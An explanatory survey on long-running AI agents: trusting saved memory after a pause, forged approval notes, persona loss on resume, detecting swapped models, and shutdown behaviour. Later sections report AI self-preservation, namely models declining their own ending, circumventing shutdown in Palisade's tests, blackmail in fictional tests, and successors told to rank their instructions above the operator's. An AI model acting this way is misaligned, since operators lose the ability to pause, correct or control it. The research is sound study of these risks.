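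Several philosophers have argued that some requirements of rationality apply over time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one, the requirement to fill in the details of plans made only in outline. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues from the norms that govern reasoning. *A Reply to the Synchronist* argues that norms over time can apply to processes, and that Hedden's attack doesn't apply to such norms. By contrast, DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on Hedden to deny that a rational agent must stay consistent with its earlier plans.

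Plans matter for agents that work over several days, because an agent that reopened every decision after every pause would get little done. If Friday's agent decided to phone the supplier before paying into a new account, Monday's agent should normally make the call without reconsidering the decision. This is a reason to carry out a saved plan, but it doesn't help establish whether the manager clicked a button, as the approval note claims. A forger can also write a false plan as easily as a false approval, so even an agent that keeps its commitments needs some way to tell which ones are its own.

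### When the environment can rewrite memory

Could a sufficiently intelligent agent detect a false memory just by thinking about it? Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studied this mathematically. They gave their agents unlimited computing power, so that no failure could be due to a lack of intelligence. They also assumed that the environment could change an agent's memory but not its code. Real agents keep their memory in files and databases, so the idea that memory is part of the environment suits them well. (*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which features of the environment served as external memory for agents that learn from rewards.)

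Orseau and Ring begin with agents that trust their memories and always act the same way given the same history. Such an agent can test a memory by running the remembered observations through its own decision rule, π, and comparing the results with the remembered actions. If any of them differ, the memory is provably false. For example, the invoice agent might find a record of itself paying into a new account without a phone call, which it would never do.

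Passing the test proves much less. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that runs normally for some number of steps, then deletes the later half of those steps from the agent's record and changes the last remaining observation. The agent notices nothing, because it would have taken every action still in the record. The environment can repeat this forever, and the number of alterations grows in proportion to elapsed time. This is rather like repeatedly restoring an old checkpoint with one altered message at the end.

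A trustworthy clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that some agents would remain easy to deceive even with such a clock. An agent that seeks rewards or correct predictions can settle into predictable behaviour, and the environment can then fabricate a complete history of the right length, containing the actions the agent would have taken. They think an agent that always seeks new knowledge could be fooled only a finite number of times, because nothing can consistently predict what it will do. This protection would conflict with the needs of a company that wants its payment agent to be predictable. They also consider an agent that encrypts its history, but this works at best in environments that allow the agent to write to its own memory.

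They do prove that acting at random can help. Suppose an environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after every step. The environment records the agent's second action and from then on rewards only a different action. A deterministic agent does the same thing after every reset, so it never gets the reward. An agent that picks between two actions by tossing a coin gets it about half the time.

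The results apply only loosely to language-model agents. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent that acts partly at random, as most language-model agents do, could check its own history. They also leave open what happens if the agent's code can change, as it effectively does when an operator replaces the model. A resumed agent may not have the remembered observations it needs to run the test, since a summary often omits them. The test would also be useless against the note about the packaging payment, because the invoice agent would normally write down approvals.

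An agent that knows its memory may be false has to consider every process that could have produced it. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose that the probability of finding memory m should be

ρ\*(m) = Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) · Σ_t γ_t

where the second sum covers the steps t at which environment q would produce m. Here w_q is the prior probability of environment q, γ_t is a weight that favours earlier steps, and Γ is the total of those weights. A possible environment thus contributes more if it was plausible to begin with and would produce this memory often. When the agent can also act, it has to work out what it would have done in pasts that it cannot remember, which leads to an infinite regress. Orseau and Ring escape by averaging over all possible sequences of actions, but suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

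*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that a more realistic agent would have some secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor modify, and a larger amount of vulnerable memory. Whether such an agent should believe a saved note after resuming then depends on whether the note was in secure or vulnerable memory.

### Trusting a successor

A related problem arises when an agent builds its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, model agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then approve further ones. They found that agents that rely on formal proof have trouble approving even an exact equal.

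Suppose agent A uses a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build B, which will follow the same rule. A cannot go through B's actions one by one, because B will face situations that A has not foreseen. So A must prove in general that whatever B does will be safe. It knows that B will act only after finding a proof in T. To get from "T proves that this is safe" to "this is safe", A needs to prove within T that

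Prov_T(S) → S

for every safety claim S that B might rely on. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that T can prove this statement only for claims S that T can already prove. A could therefore vouch for B only by proving each of B's conclusions itself, and then it would hardly need B. It could adopt a stronger system that proves T reliable, but B would then be using a weaker system than A, and B's own successor would need a weaker one still.

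*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) treats reliable reasoning about one's future versions as part of making self-improving AI safe. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that the difficulty is reasoning about a system much like yourself whose exact outputs you can't predict. People understood how the chess computer Deep Blue searched for moves, so they could be confident it was trying to win even though they couldn't predict its moves.

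Weakening the demand for proof can create the opposite problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one model based on formal logic, naive approaches either stop an agent from justifying obviously safe changes to itself or let it put off an important task forever because each version trusts a later one to do it. An invoice agent could do something similar if every session left a note that the next one would phone the supplier.

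Agents that reason with probabilities do not face Löb's obstacle in this form. Demski and colleagues say one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent following a particular decision theory would never strictly prefer to modify itself. They call their results sketches, and one assumption is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is.

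A resumed agent is a successor only in a limited sense. If the same model continues from the full transcript, nobody has redesigned how it makes decisions, and the company can learn a lot about it by testing it. A new model or a rewritten system prompt makes it more like B. The trust problem also differs, because A must trust choices that B has not yet made, while Tuesday's agent must trust a record that already exists. Trusting a record is easier in one respect, since past events leave traces elsewhere and the agent can ask the manager or check the accounting system.

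Solving the problem of successors wouldn't tell Tuesday's agent whether to believe its note, either. Demski and colleagues treat an agent's memory as part of what it observes, so their theorems concern how the agent responds to a memory, not whether the memory is true. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply proofs with each change, so that facts about the whole system can be proved. But proofs about the program wouldn't show that a manager clicked a button on Monday.

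### How much a note proves

How much Tuesday's agent should believe the note can be worked out with ordinary probability. Suppose that this manager approves 60 percent of such requests, so before reading its memory the agent should give the approval a probability of 0.6. Suppose also that a real approval leaves a note 95 percent of the time, and that f is the probability of finding such a note when she did not approve. By Bayes' theorem,

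P(approved | note) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × f)

The table also gives the average loss from paying immediately, if paying without approval means losing the whole €18,400.

| Chance of a false note (f) | Belief in the approval after reading the note | Average loss from paying at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.993 | €128 |
| 0.2 | 0.877 | €2,265 |
| 1 | 0.588 | €7,588 |

The last row describes a memory file that anyone can write to, in which somebody always inserts a note when there was no approval. Finding the note is then no evidence of approval. It lowers belief slightly below 0.6, because real approvals leave a note only 95 percent of the time. If a forger also added the note in the other 5 percent of cases, belief would stay at exactly 0.6. The same problem arises in Shangri La, where the traveller ends up remembering the mountains whichever way they went.

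Only f changes from row to row, while the note's wording and the agent's intelligence stay the same. f depends on the storage channel, meaning everything that can put text into the file. This includes other sessions, other users and the agent itself, which may have misread an email and recorded an approval that never happened. The agent can't discover f by studying the note. A second line stating that the file is reliable wouldn't help, since whoever forged the first line could have written that one too.

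A second note helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. With f at 0.2, two such notes would raise belief to about 0.97. If the software copied one from the other, belief would stay at 0.88.

The amount at stake determines how low f needs to be. Suppose that asking the manager again costs €50 in delay and always reveals the truth. Paying at once is then worthwhile only if the chance that she did not approve is below 50/18,400, or about 0.27 percent, which requires f to be below roughly 0.004. A file with a false-note rate of one in a hundred isn't reliable enough for this payment, though it would be fine for remembering that the supplier tends to send duplicates.

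Estimating f from an average can also mislead operators. Even if only one note in a thousand is false across the whole file, the false notes are likely to be concentrated among approvals and bank details, because a thief has no reason to forge notes about duplicates. Experiments on memory poisoning suggest how often such attacks can succeed. Signatures and counters can lower f by exposing forged or outdated records, but they can't correct a mistake that the agent itself saved.

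The company could keep approvals in a part of the accounting system that only the manager's login can change. The agent's memory file could then contain just the request number, which the agent would use to look up her decision before paying. If someone changed the number, the agent would find no approval, or one for a different invoice, and would have to ask her again.

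## Does the same persona return after a resume?

Operators often use the system prompt to give an agent a persona with its own name and role. If the agent answers in its usual manner after a pause, colleagues who are used to the persona tend to assume that everything else they relied on has come back too. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a case in which that assumption failed.

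### The agent that stopped being Paul

Paul was a personal agent that ran around the clock. It used Claude Opus 4.5, and its harness was a customised version of OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents. Its user talked to it on Discord. Between conversations, the harness sent it automated "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check whether anything needed attention. If nothing did, it replied with a fixed acknowledgement.

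In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting to the agent, which had been speaking as Paul. The agent referred to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could message the user on Discord. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and on the next turn the agent spoke as Paul again.

Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated automated messages had displaced the persona. He recovered the session from a backup and rebuilt it, keeping the persona in the system prompt throughout. In 46 attempts, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation, the agent never failed.

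The cause was in the harness's source code. OpenClaw started a session with a command that added the persona to the system prompt. It resumed the session for each later message with a different command, which left the persona out, and nothing else in the system had stored it. Every turn after the first therefore ran without the persona, the heartbeat instructions or the information about Discord.

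Fraile Navarro confirmed this with a logging proxy, a program that records each request sent to the model. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The missing text was exactly what OpenClaw had added. The 21-message conversation history arrived intact, so anyone who read only the transcript would have found nothing wrong.

This is an easy mistake for a developer to make. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* lists text added to the system prompt as lasting for the "session only", but a conversation that feels like one session to its user may consist of many separate launches. The sample configuration in OpenClaw's *CLI backends* sets the option for when to send the system prompt to "first". Three months after the incident, someone else independently reported the same fault. OpenClaw's developers then made sending the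 persona on every turn the default, but kept the old behaviour as an option.

### What it took to lose the persona

Fraile Navarro tested the fault by running some sessions in which the harness supplied the persona on every turn and others in which it did so only on the first, as in the incident. Each session received 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then the user's original greeting. He counted a session as a failure if the agent put the heartbeat acknowledgement in its reply, failed to recognise that the user was talking to it on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else.

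None of the 20 sessions failed when the persona was supplied on every turn. Without it, 37 of 40 failed, and the agent treated Paul as someone else in 31 of the 40.

A single heartbeat was enough to cause failure in all 10 sessions that had one. Extra heartbeats didn't make failure more likely, but they changed how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half of the agents answered the greeting with only the acknowledgement. After fifteen, none did, and more of them explained that the message was meant for Paul. The harness dropped any reply that contained only the acknowledgement, so in 9 of the 37 failures the user would have received no answer.

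Removing the persona text did not always cause a failure. A follow-up replaced the heartbeats with a conversation in which a person often referred to the persona. When the harness then resumed without the persona text, 0 of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. This kind of history can therefore sustain a persona, at least for a short time. The follow-up changed both who was talking to the agent and what they talked about, so it doesn't show which change made the difference.

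The agent behaved normally in 10 of 10 sessions when the harness restored the persona text for the greeting. It also behaved normally in another 10 of 10 when the restored text omitted the line naming Discord as the channel, so that line wasn't needed to fix the problem. In five other conversations, the harness left the persona out on one turn and restored it on the next, and all five agents went from treating Paul as someone else to speaking as Paul. This is good evidence that the missing text mattered, because each switch happened within a single conversation.

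### Who "I" refers to

In the original incident, contradicting the agent seemed to bring Paul back. When Fraile Navarro sent the same contradiction to the 37 agents that had failed, only 13 returned to normal conversation. He also asked agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had received the persona on every turn. Most of the other apparently recovered agents answered as Claude and did not accept that they were Paul.

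In another test, he removed the name "Paul" from the greeting. None of the 10 agents without the persona text treated Paul as someone else, and their replies seemed normal. But when he asked them directly, all 10 identified themselves as Claude. The name had therefore exposed the change in the earlier sessions without causing it.

Fraile Navarro distinguishes a *represented* identity from an *enacted* one. Paul was represented throughout, because the history was full of his name and messages and the model could refer to them. Paul was enacted only when the model spoke as him, using "I" to mean Paul. Without the persona text, "I" usually meant Claude, the model's default identity. An invoice agent that resumed this way might attribute Friday's messages, including its own promise to phone the supplier, to another agent.

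The figure of 17 out of 17 makes the result look slightly cleaner than it was, because Fraile Navarro changed the scoring after his coders disagreed. Many replies mentioned both identities, such as "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood". Under the original rules, three AI coders counted from 6 to all 17 of the control agents as Paul. A stricter version counted an agent as Paul only if its reply did not mention the model, and no agent in either group qualified. The final version scores each reply by which identity it puts in the first person, and all three coders then agreed on every reply. The two groups also differed clearly under the original rules (0 of 18 against 15 of 17 according to the main judge), so the finding doesn't depend on the revision.

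The study covers one model family and one type of deployment, and most comparisons used 5 to 20 sessions. Even with no failures in 20 sessions, the true failure rate could be around 16 percent. The heartbeats also came in quick succession, whereas a real agent might receive them over several days.

A more basic difficulty is that "I'm Claude" is a true answer. Fraile Navarro did not test whether the agents that gave it did worse work. The answer is still a useful warning sign, because the text that contains the persona often also contains the agent's instructions, and in Paul's case both disappeared together.

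### Measuring whether a persona lasts

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes more general measurements of whether an agent can state its assigned name and role, remember earlier parts of a session, answer rephrased questions consistently, describe itself the same way after a restart, and return to normal after a disturbance.

For restarts, they start the agent D times and ask each time who it is and what it is trying to do. If Fₜ is the answer at start t and d measures how different two answers are, the persistence score is

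P = 1/(D − 1) · Σₜ max(0, 1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / (d_max + ε))

where the sum runs over each pair of consecutive answers, d_max is the largest difference between any two answers in the series, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

This formula works poorly for a single pause. With one answer from before and one from after, d_max is the difference between them, so the score is close to 0 unless the answers are identical. The formula also gives steady drift a high score. If eleven answers move away from the original in ten equal steps, each step is a tenth of d_max and P is 0.9, even though the last answer is the farthest from the first.

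Perrier and Bennett tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. It scored 0 for stating its name and role in all five experiments, although they suggest that their matching rule may have been too strict. Persistence was 1 in three experiments and 0 in the other two. In one experiment, persistence was perfect with and without a system for retrieving memories, but the agent planned better without it. They could therefore infer little from a stable self-description about how well the agent would do its job.

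*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes self-description from behaviour. Its benchmark, PAI-Bench, gives an agent a written identity that includes its name, mission, values, "direct parent" (the identity it descends from) and way of addressing its collaborator. The harness loads this identity from a private file at the start of each conversation. Some questions test whether the agent can recall single facts, combine them into a description of itself, and act on its values in a new situation. Others test whether it resists false claims about its identity and accepts authorised changes to it.

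Zhao and Zhao put 32 questions to three versions of GPT-5.6, each with sixteen invented identities, for a total of 48 combinations of model and identity. They searched the answers for the exact names and phrases.

| Fact | Stated when asked directly | Stated in a free self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | 48 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Direct parent | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Form of address for the collaborator | 48 of 48 | 42 of 48 |

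The agents recalled their parent perfectly when asked directly, but almost never mentioned it when asked to describe themselves, including where they came from. In 39 of the 48 self-descriptions, they gave the label of the software they ran in. In a follow-up with eight identities, Zhao and Zhao asked for three specific facts, and the number of self-descriptions containing all three rose from 0 to 7. The agents had access to these facts all along. The omission is minor, but it shows that an agent can leave a fact out of a free description and still give it correctly when asked directly, so neither result reliably predicts the other.

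Scores for acting on the identity ranged from 56 to 83 percent across versions, with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. When Claude Opus 5 regraded half of the answers, its overall average was 12.5 percentage points lower, and the two judges gave the same grade only 48 percent of the time. Operators should therefore be wary of using such a score as a pass mark. Zhao and Zhao also tested only fresh installations, so PAI-Bench has not yet been used to measure an agent before and after a real pause or move.

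### The same persona on another model

Unlike Paul, who lost his persona but kept his model, an agent can keep its persona when its model is replaced. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models from different developers the same persona and memories. The persona treated rules as non-negotiable, and the memories recorded three occasions on which the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. In each run, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a workplace decision to make, and then pushed back on its choice.

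Across 5,760 runs, every agent promised strong or absolute compliance. Under pressure, with the persona and memories loaded, Gemma4-31B followed the rules 97.1 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 94.5 percent and GLM-5.3-Flash 93.8 percent. Gemma's lead over each of the others was statistically significant without correction for multiple comparisons, though only barely over DeepSeek. Reloading the same model changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two. Adding a note telling the agent that its values were unchanged despite its new infrastructure did not clearly help either.

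These are small differences on multiple-choice questions. Still, if a finance manager had asked the agent on Monday whether it would follow the payment rules, all three models would have given the same reassuring answer.

A full transcript can make a new model even harder to notice. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of related tasks and found that the new model tended to pick up its predecessor's habits. In online shopping, for example, Qwen3.5-4B normally typed short search queries. After inheriting the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote more detailed ones, and its success rate rose by about 35 percentage points. Bad habits carried over too, so the larger model did worse with the smaller one's history.

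Summarising the history reduced this copying. Averaged over three kinds of task, the small model succeeded 28.6 percent of the time with the large model's full history and 14.7 percent with summaries. So an agent that resumes from a full transcript may keep its familiar style after a change of model until the harness compacts the context.

### Detecting a replaced model

An agent's model can change without its operator choosing to change it. When OpenAI introduced its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it sent requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the request logs showed which model had answered, but not all of its products notified users yet. OpenClaw can switch to another company's model when the usual provider is down. In the case OpenClaw describes, the replacement receives the latest summary and some recent turns,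 with tool calls and their results shortened to hints.

Some sellers also appear to mislabel the models they sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models. They used fingerprinting, which means they sent each model chosen questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed. For instance, two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled a small open model called GLM-4-9B. The resellers' supply routes were undocumented, so the failure rate is weak evidence about official providers.

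Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on set-ups where they knew which model was answering. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3 percent of cases where the model was the one claimed and missed 5 percent of replacements. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source, missed almost 19 percent of replacements. They treat a fingerprint match as evidence, but not proof, of a model's identity, and warn that passing once doesn't guarantee which model will answer later requests.

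If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a genuine copy for comparison. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service's answers with those of such a copy, using ordinary-looking questions so that a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that replace the model for only some requests. It scores each answer by how surprising the genuine model would find it:

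z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of the probability the genuine model gives it), Hₜ is the surprise expected if the genuine model had written that token, and σₜ² is the variance. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all answers together, so the method first adjusts for this shift and then counts the answers that still score above 3.

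With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, it had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups. It always detected DeepSeek when it was substituted for Qwen3.8-27B. The previous version of Qwen was much harder to detect, and detection rates ranged from 69 percent down to zero depending on the length of the answers and who was serving the model. This is a problem for operators of long-running agents, because those agents may well be moved between neighbouring versions of one model. The method also can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT, because an outside auditor has no copy to run.

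Any of these tests might have missed what happened to Paul, whose model never changed. *API-TAIL* even treats differences in a provider's default system prompt as legitimate variation.

### How much a normal conversation proves

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the harness left out the persona text when it resumed the invoice agent. The finance manager writes, "Good morning, has the packaging payment gone out?", and receives a sensible reply. When Fraile Navarro tested agents without using the name in the greeting, all 10 that lacked the persona text seemed healthy. If the invoice agent is similar, a sensible reply is about equally likely with or without the text, so the chance that the text is missing stays at about 10 percent.

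Asking the agent who it is would be more informative. At rates of 1 in 18 and 17 in 17, an answer in the persona's name would lower the chance to about 0.6 percent. Those rates come from a small study of a different agent, and the calculation concerns only the persona text. A new model given the same text would probably also answer with the right name.

The sensible reply shows that the model received enough of Friday's conversation to continue it. To find out whether the rest came back, the operator can compare the system prompt in Monday's request with Friday's, check the model name in the provider's log, and give the agent a test invoice with changed bank details to see whether it asks for a phone call.

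## How does an agent's view of its own continuity affect what it does?

Suppose the invoice agent is matching the packaging invoice to its purchase order late on Friday afternoon when the operator tells it to stop until Monday. The agent could save its notes and stop. It could also ignore the message, hurry the payment through first, or leave instructions for whichever agent starts on Monday. Paul's case showed that a missing piece of text can change whom an agent means by "I". An agent's behavior before a pause may also depend on what it means by "I" and what it expects to happen to that thing. "Resisting" a pause describes only the agent's behavior and doesn't imply that it fears anything.

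### Why an agent might resist a pause

An agent cannot finish its work while it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to keep running. Writers on AI safety call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different final goals would share this intermediate one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a precise version in *The Shutdown Problem*. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Under six assumptions, it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

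Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the informal argument that agents will resist shutdown is incomplete. An agent may have several goals, and some, such as respecting people's preferences, can count against staying switched on. Whether the agent resists then depends on how it weighs these goals.

A pause also gives an agent less reason to resist than a permanent shutdown does. Suppose that finishing the work is worth V to the agent, that it expects to resume and finish with probability p, that the delay costs it D, and that resisting costs it C. (C is high for an agent that gives weight to its operator's instructions.) If the agent would certainly finish by carrying on, resisting is worthwhile only when

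(1 − p)V + D > C

In a permanent shutdown, p is 0. A believable promise to resume the agent brings p close to 1 but doesn't change D. If the agent is still paused when the supplier's early-payment discount expires at midnight on Friday, it loses the discount even if the promise is sincere.

### Safe interruptibility

A related problem is that an agent may learn from past interruptions to avoid future ones. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In the paper's example, a robot earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes in a warehouse. But half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes.

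Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, and not as something that happens in its environment. Let π be the agent's own policy, meaning its probability of taking each action a after a history h, and let π_INT be the behaviour that the operator imposes. I(h) says whether to interrupt, and θₜ limits how often the interruption takes effect. The agent then acts according to

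π′(a | h) = θₜI(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜI(h)) · π(a | h)

An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still approaches the best behaviour for a world in which nobody will ever interrupt it again. θₜ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to start below 1 so that the agent can explore enough to learn, and then rise towards 1. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says the agent should neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

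Some learning methods don't teach an agent to avoid interruptions. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available next, even if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, so an interruption that reduces reward also lowers the estimate for the action that came before it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proofs assume, among other things, a finite set of situations that the agent can keep revisiting.

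The result is of limited use for the invoice agent. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which include much of the reinforcement learning used on language models, can easily gain the same property. The agent's weights also stay the same over the weekend, so it learns nothing from Friday's pause in the sense the theory covers. Any resistance would come from its earlier training and the text in its context. Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Interruptibility* that the method changes only what happens after an interruption, so it doesn't deal with an agent that foresees one.

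Orseau and Armstrong leave open the problem of announced pauses. An agent that knows it will stop at 2 a.m. every night should not resist the pause, but should prepare for it so that its work suffers little. The invoice agent should therefore save its notes but not rush the payment, even though concern for the unfinished task could motivate both.

### Training a model to say what it is

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho tested whether a model's idea of itself changes what it chooses. They took one open-weight model from each of five families (DeepSeek, Gemma, gpt-oss, Muse and Qwen) and trained a separate copy of it in each of five self-conceptions, producing 25 variants:

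- A *weights* model learned that it was one exact set of trained parameters and would end when no copy existed anywhere.
- An *instance* model learned that it was one running process with its current context, and would end with that process even if somebody preserved or replayed the context.
- A *family* model learned that it was a whole line of model versions.
- A *goal* model learned that it was its objective, so that any system pursuing that objective was also itself.
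- A *preference* model learned the same about its stable preferences.

The model learned each self-conception from 1,200 short exchanges in which it answered a question about its identity. Another AI model reviewed the exchanges to keep out preferences, intentions, value judgements and claims about consciousness. The training text therefore described what would end the model without saying that ending was bad.

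Hao and Ho then told the model that a maintainer wanted to end one of these five things and leave the others alone, and asked it to approve or decline. They report that each kind of model became more likely to decline the change that would end what it had learned to call itself. The increase was 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preference.

Hao and Ho describe those figures as changes from the untrained models, but a rise of 24 points was impossible because untrained models already declined to have their preferences replaced about 97 percent of the time. The paper's results for individual models suggest that these figures mostly compare each variant with the other four kinds of trained model. The table shows the published figures alongside the average change from the untrained models, calculated from those individual results. Its last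 column covers the scenario closest to a pause, in which a restart ends the running process and a new process with the same parameters takes over.

| Self-conception | Published rise in declining its own ending | Change from untrained models | Declined a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 points | +18 points | 11% |
| Instance | 52 points | +32 points | 62% |
| Family | 27 points | +43 points | 3% |
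| Goal | 8 points | 0 points | 4% |
| Preference | 24 points | −6 points | 9% |

The comparison between trained models still supports the main finding, that a model's self-conception affects which changes it objects to. There is good evidence that training raised resistance above its starting level for weights, instance and family, but none for goal and preference. The starting levels also varied widely. Before training, Gemma declined every restart and DeepSeek declined none.

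In a second test, models ranked what to carry over to a new deployment. Weights models ranked their exact parameters first about 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for untrained models. Instance models ranked their conversation history and memories first 57 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent.

### Copies and successors

Four of the five self-conceptions allow a model to exist in several places at once. Hao and Ho asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere was the model itself, and whether the model would let such a copy or an unrelated system replace it. They also asked whether it would approve making a copy of itself that served no purpose for the task.

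| Self-conception | "That copy is me" | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |

Except for the instance models, the trained models became less resistant to being replaced by a copy and more resistant to being replaced by anything else. They also became more willing to multiply. Reassuring an agent that it would live on in its copies might therefore make it easier to stop but also more eager to have copies.

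The models next configured a more capable successor. Untrained models told it to follow the operator 96 percent of the time. Family, goal and preference models did so only 41 to 46 percent of the time, and about as often trained it to see itself as their continuation. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but in the scenario the operator leaves the decision to the model. More worryingly, preference models chose 17 percent of the time to have the successor put their own and their backup's instructions before the operator's, which untrained models never did.

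All five kinds of model gave extra weight to their own self-conception 67 to 88 percent of the time when they prepared a successor's training data. In a last scenario, family, goal and preference models almost always gave the successor the thing they identified with. But untrained models kept their own preferences in 98 percent of answers, so training didn't create that tendency.

Telling a model that its replacement is a fine-tuned version of itself may also reduce its bias toward self-preservation. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the old system and once as the new one. Thirteen models argued for whichever system they were playing in more than 40 percent of cases. Describing the new system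 as a fine-tuned version of the old one cut this rate by 8.7 percentage points in one version of Qwen3-30B and by 16.5 points in a version that reasons before answering. The reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between ordinary runs, so its larger drop is less certain.

### What written scenarios leave out

All of these models chose from options a researcher had written. None had tools or access to its own weights. Hao and Ho also trained each variant only once. To resist a pause, a deployed agent would have to notice it coming, think of a way to avoid it and carry that out, probably while working on something else.

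Some evidence suggests that these attitudes carry over to longer conversations. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single exchanges in which they argued for their own continued operation. The attitude also appeared when an AI auditor talked with the models for up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement or migration. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation even though it contained only clear advocacy, with no refusal or deception.

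Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts and found 698 cases of AI systems acting against users' intentions or behaving deceptively or covertly. That category covers much more than avoiding a pause. Anthropic had seen models blackmail officials in fictional tests, but said it had not seen such behaviour in the deployment of Claude.

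### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025 the research organisation Palisade gave models tools and a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* gives different figures for Palisade's follow-up, in which Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent after such an instruction. Palisade tried several wordings and placements, which may explain the difference.

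Futurism also reports that the sentence "You will never run again" in particular seemed to provoke disobedience. If the effect is real, it matters here because the sentence rules out resuming. But the sentence also makes the message more dramatic and implies that the model will never finish the task, so the effect can't show that the model cared about its own survival.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that models resist shutdown because they have a task to finish. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was interrupted while working on maths problems, it immediately complied with the shutdown 7 percent of the time, or 84 percent when the researchers had told it in advance to comply. When it didn't comply, it reasoned about finishing the maths or saving its progress. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs,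 even when the researchers said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved the same way.

A reader of the post objected that a model which obeys a clear instruction may still have worked out that staying on would help it. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow motive, avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, and give no additional evidence of a general drive to survive. The distinction matters for a pause because a promise that the task will be finished later addresses the narrow motive.

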